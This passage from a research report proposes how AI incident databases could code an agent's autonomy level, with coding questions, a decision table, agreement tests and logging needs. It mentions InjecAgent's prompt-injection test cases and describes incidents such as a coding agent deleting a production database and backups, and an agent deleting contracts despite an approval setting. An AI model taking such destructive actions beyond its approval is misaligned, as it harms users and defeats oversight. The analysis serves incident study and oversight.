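The Registry is well suited to finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that check whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, but the Registry contains 92 safety failures without one, 87 of them with realized harm. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss this kind of failure. Recoding the autonomy level of all 92 failures would not change this conclusion.

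An experiment is a better way to find out whether approval reduces harm than any of these records. Wang and colleagues propose evaluations that keep the model and the task fixed and change only how the agent is set up, then check whether a user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. The experimenter would know the configured autonomy level in every run and could count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

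## Designing an autonomy field that coders can apply

Incident databases can record an agent's autonomy in three main ways. Coders can pick one level from a graded scale, as in the Registry, or sort incidents into two broad bands, as Wang and colleagues did. They can also answer a few factual questions, and a fixed rule then converts the answers into a level. This third option is a proposal based on the evidence about the other two. It is not an adopted standard, and its reliability is still unknown.

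| | Single graded level | Two broad bands | Questions and a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Poor in Aiken's survey; unmeasured in the Registry | Kappa of 0.95 between two researchers | Unmeasured |
| Detail | Several levels, but not the facts behind them | Approving, delegating and observing look the same | Each fact has its own entry |
| Coding time | One choice, often a hard one | One choice, usually easy | Three answers, each with evidence |
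| Communication | Easy to sort, chart and quote | Easy to quote and easy to misread | Most readers will need the derived level |

### What each design costs

A coder who picks a single autonomy level has to decide whether a person approved the action, whether anyone was watching, and how much each fact matters, but the database records only the level. If two coders enter different levels, nobody can tell whether they interpreted the article or the codebook differently.

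When coders must choose a single level, loose wording also has a lot of influence on their choice. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes both the agent and its decision as "autonomous", but neither use of the word shows whether Cursor, the coding tool, had asked anyone to approve the command. A coder who had to choose one level from that entry would still be tempted to pick the highest.

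With two bands, coders avoid most of these hard choices, which probably explains much of the high kappa. Two bands suit a broad comparison of how failures differ, but not a database for studying approval.

Separate questions would show which fact the coders disagreed about. They would also let database maintainers recalculate every autonomy level if the definitions changed, so a new codebook wouldn't create a false trend. But splitting a judgement into parts doesn't guarantee better agreement. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of two answers, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on both answers only 81% of the time.

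The questions also take time. Five extra minutes for each of the AI Incident Database's 1,505 incidents would add about 125 hours. CSET stopped applying its taxonomy after nearly 300 incidents, so a field that takes long to code may stay empty. Aiken warns that each added characteristic lengthens a scheme, makes systems harder to compare and may require proprietary information. When her respondents classified the structure of a system's input data, their answers for three systems were no better than random. The questions should therefore be few and about things that a user or an engineer could have witnessed.

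### The case for keeping a single level

There is a good case for coding a single autonomy level, because most readers want something they can sort by. If a database published only the answers to separate questions, each researcher would combine them differently, and their counts of "supervised" incidents wouldn't match. An experienced coder assigning a level can also use context that no question covers, such as an hour-by-hour account of what an agent did overnight.

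The most serious objection to separate questions is that most answers may be "unknown", because sources rarely describe safeguards. The database would then be accurate, but most incidents in it could be at any autonomy level, which wouldn't help someone who has to choose an agent's settings soon.

A database can meet the first objection by using a rule to turn the answers into a single published level. Missing facts are a harder problem. A graded scale doesn't supply them either, because the coder has to guess, but an informed guess can still be useful. Coders could therefore enter a "most likely level" in a separate field, which analysts would leave out of their main counts. For a small database with one experienced coder, a single level with an "unknown" option and a supporting quotation may well be enough.

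### Three entries and a rule

All three entries concern the last action the agent took before the harm.

- **Approval setting:** Did the settings require a person's approval for an action with this effect, such as deleting data or spending money?
- **Approval given:** Did the action pass through an approval step, waiting there until a person agreed to it?
- **Chance to intervene:** Was a person watching, with the means and the time to stop the action before it did harm?

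The setting refers to effects because an agent can often reach the same result by another route. The consultant's agent deleted her contracts through a mail filter while "ask before deleting" was on, so the coder answers yes, even though nobody had thought of filters.

Typing "ask me first" to an agent doesn't count as an approval step, and neither does approval by another AI agent. Clicking "approve" without reading does count, so the consultant who did it 300 times was in the loop. Whether she understood the requests matters, but public sources rarely show this, so it belongs in an optional note. With any approval step, some users will approve requests without reading them, and a company deciding whether to rely on such a step should see the resulting incidents among the approved ones.

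Coders answer each question "yes", "no" or "unknown", and record a quotation and a tag for the evidence: stated, inferred, disputed or absent. If the evidence is disputed or absent, the answer must be "unknown". Coders can't answer "no" just because a source doesn't mention an approval request. The rule then determines the exercised level from the answers.

| Approval given | Chance to intervene | Level |
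|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | In the loop |
| No | Yes | On the loop |
| No | No | Out of the loop |
| No | Unknown | On or out of the loop |
| Unknown | Yes | In or on the loop |
| Unknown | No | In or out of the loop |
| Unknown | Unknown | Any of the three |

The approval setting isn't in the table because it describes configured autonomy. If the setting is "no", there was no approval step, so "approval given" must also be "no", and the form can reject a "yes". If the setting is "yes" and "approval given" is "no", the agent acted without the required approval. With both entries, an analyst can find these failures and group incidents by either kind of autonomy.

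The Registry already derives some of its labels by rule, though not for autonomy. Kumar and colleagues map its records to a list of security risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 175 have labels that come from rules alone, and curators overrode the rules in five. The Registry stores a reason for every label. Curators should also be able to override an autonomy rule and record why, because the rule will eventually give a clearly wrong answer for some incident.

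### The PocketOS case

In the PocketOS case, the hosting company Railway didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion, but Cursor could have, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, doesn't say which mode Cursor was in. The approval setting is unknown because the evidence is absent. The safety rules that the agent quoted afterwards were only text, so they don't show what the setting was. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the agent as "allowed to operate" with access to live systems, but having access doesn't mean the deletion was approved.

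Probably nobody approved the command, but the main evidence is that Crane doesn't mention a request for approval, so under the rule about silence a coder records "unknown". For the chance to intervene, a coder can infer "no" whether or not Crane was watching, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

Under the rule, the coder enters "in or out of the loop". The coder could also mark "out of the loop" as the most likely level. An analyst calculating bounds would count the incident as "in the loop" for one bound and "out of the loop" for the other. The field has to list the possible levels because they aren't adjacent here. On a numbered scale, a coder might choose the midpoint and enter "on the loop", the only level the evidence rules out.

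Cursor's log from that afternoon could determine the level. If the agent was allowed to run commands without asking, both approval entries become "no" and the level is "out of the loop". If an employee saw the command and clicked "run", both become "yes" and the level is "in the loop". If an approval prompt should have appeared but didn't, the level is "out of the loop" and the incident also counts as a failed approval step. Each case would need a quite different repair.

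### Writing the codebook

Descriptive labels did best in Aiken's survey, so the menu should offer "a person approved this action" rather than "low autonomy". The summary grid also helped, so the rule's table should be on the same page as the questions. Ratings varied more when a description lacked a specific use case, another reason to ask about one action rather than a whole product.

The respondents asked for clearer definitions and more examples, which are easy to provide. Each entry needs examples of a clear yes, a clear no, an unknown and a few awkward cases, with the reasons for each answer.

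The "unknown" answer follows the Registry's use of missing values, and the "disputed" tag follows its flags for debatable roles. They would let analysts calculate bounds for autonomy, as Kumar and colleagues did for the agent's role.

MIT's pilot used a method that could improve the wording of an autonomy field. Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind the models' ratings, especially those that differed from the human consensus, and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tried each separately and then all five together, and Opus did best with the combined version. The clarifications concerned legal risk levels, but a team writing an autonomy codebook could collect coders' reasons in the same way, revise the text, and then test it on incidents not used in the revision.

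### A test of the field

At least two coders who didn't write the codebook should independently code about 200 incidents from the same sources. Half the incidents should be a random sample, and half should be cases near the boundary between approving and observing, such as those where a report mentions a permission prompt, an automatic mode or someone watching the screen. A random sample alone would probably contain too few of these boundary cases, since approval-gated records are rare in the Registry. Agreement should be reported separately for each half, because agreement on the hard cases will understate agreement in ordinary use.

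The results should include agreement for each level. One simple measure is twice the number of incidents that both coders put at a level, divided by the total number of times the two coders used that level. Suppose each coder labels 20 of the 200 incidents "in the loop", but only 10 of these are the same incidents, and the coders agree on the 170 incidents that neither gave that label. They agree on 180 of 200 incidents (90%), but their agreement on "in the loop" is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20), or 50%.

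Two coders could agree very well by entering "unknown" nearly every time, so the test should also report agreement where both gave a definite answer, and the share of incidents for which the rule yields one level. When coders' levels differ, it matters whether they contradict each other, as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" do, or are compatible. "Out of the loop" and "in or out of the loop" are compatible, because the coder who entered the second was just more cautious.

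Coders should not see an incident's outcome, because knowing how badly it ended may affect their answers. An assistant could remove descriptions of the damage from the reports, but the damage is hard to hide in a report about a deleted database. Where that fails, the test could vary the ending, as Lea and colleagues did with hospital incidents. Some coders would read that the company recovered its data within an hour, and others that it lost everything. If the second group more often answered that nobody had approved the action, the outcome would be affecting the codes.

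None of this would show that the coders' answers are true. To test that, researchers could stage a few dozen sessions with an email agent, record the settings and every click, and write a short news story about each session. Because they would know the right answers, they could count how often coders found them and how often coders gave a definite answer that the story didn't support.

Another group should code the same incidents with a single graded level while someone times both groups. If the single level gave equally good agreement on the boundary cases in half the time, the extra questions would be hard to justify. The researchers should decide what counts as good enough before they see the results.

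### Records that would settle the unknowns

Even with better questions, coders can't recover facts that nobody published. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need to find an incident's causes, in three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The list covers most of what the three entries require, although it wasn't written for coding autonomy.

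| Entry | Most useful records | Who is likely to have them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval setting | Settings in force that day; product version and change log | User, deployer or developer |
| Approval given | Prompts shown and replies received, with times | Deployer or developer |
| Chance to intervene | Times of each action; state of the tool before and after; the person's own account | Deployer, tool provider and the person |

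A log of the model's inputs and outputs may omit approval prompts, because these usually come from the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its user and tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for each component. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that logs can tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user, and coders need that link to code approval.

Even good logs have gaps. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log doesn't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. The same gap could arise if a user had clicked "always allow" a week earlier. Logs also can't show whether anyone was looking at the screen, so investigators would still have to ask.

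They would also have to ask quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. A database editor who finds a story two months after the incident may be too late. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation or when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases.

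Besides the autonomy level and whether a checkpoint existed, Wang and colleagues want repositories to record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether the outcome could be undone, and who bore the harm. The number of actions is the most interesting addition because it measures how far the agent went without human input, and coders don't have to assign a level. "Action" would need a strict definition, since deleting 300 emails could take one command or 300. The PocketOS deletion took a single command, but the agent had already taken other actions, including finding the access token. Reversibility should have its own field because being able to restore data is different from being able to stop the deletion.

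There are serious objections to releasing logs. The consultant's log would contain her clients' emails. A company's log might contain passwords, confidential contracts or a vendor's unpublished instructions to its model. Ezell and colleagues add that organisations are unsure about their liability for documenting and sharing incidents, which discourages full reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that reporting systems in other industries rarely aim both to help people learn and to hold companies accountable, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports.

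The autonomy field needs very little of this material. An extract could show that deletions required approval, that a prompt appeared at 14:03:10 and that someone clicked "approve" one second later, without including any email text. That would answer most of the privacy objection. The commercial objection would remain, because a vendor has a reason to publish the extract when the user approved the action and to withhold it when the prompt failed. Voluntary extracts could therefore over-represent incidents involving careless users.

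It would be better if vendors supplied the same short extract for every reported incident, or if an investigator bound by confidentiality read the full log and published only the three answers and their evidence tags. Outsiders would have to trust the investigator, and Ezell and colleagues note that there are still few ways to hold such private investigations to account. It would help if a second investigator periodically checked a sample.

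Databases should also collect accounts from more than one party. Wei and Heim describe a precedent in US records of aircraft hitting wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports themselves and contributed to another 7% that also drew on other sources.
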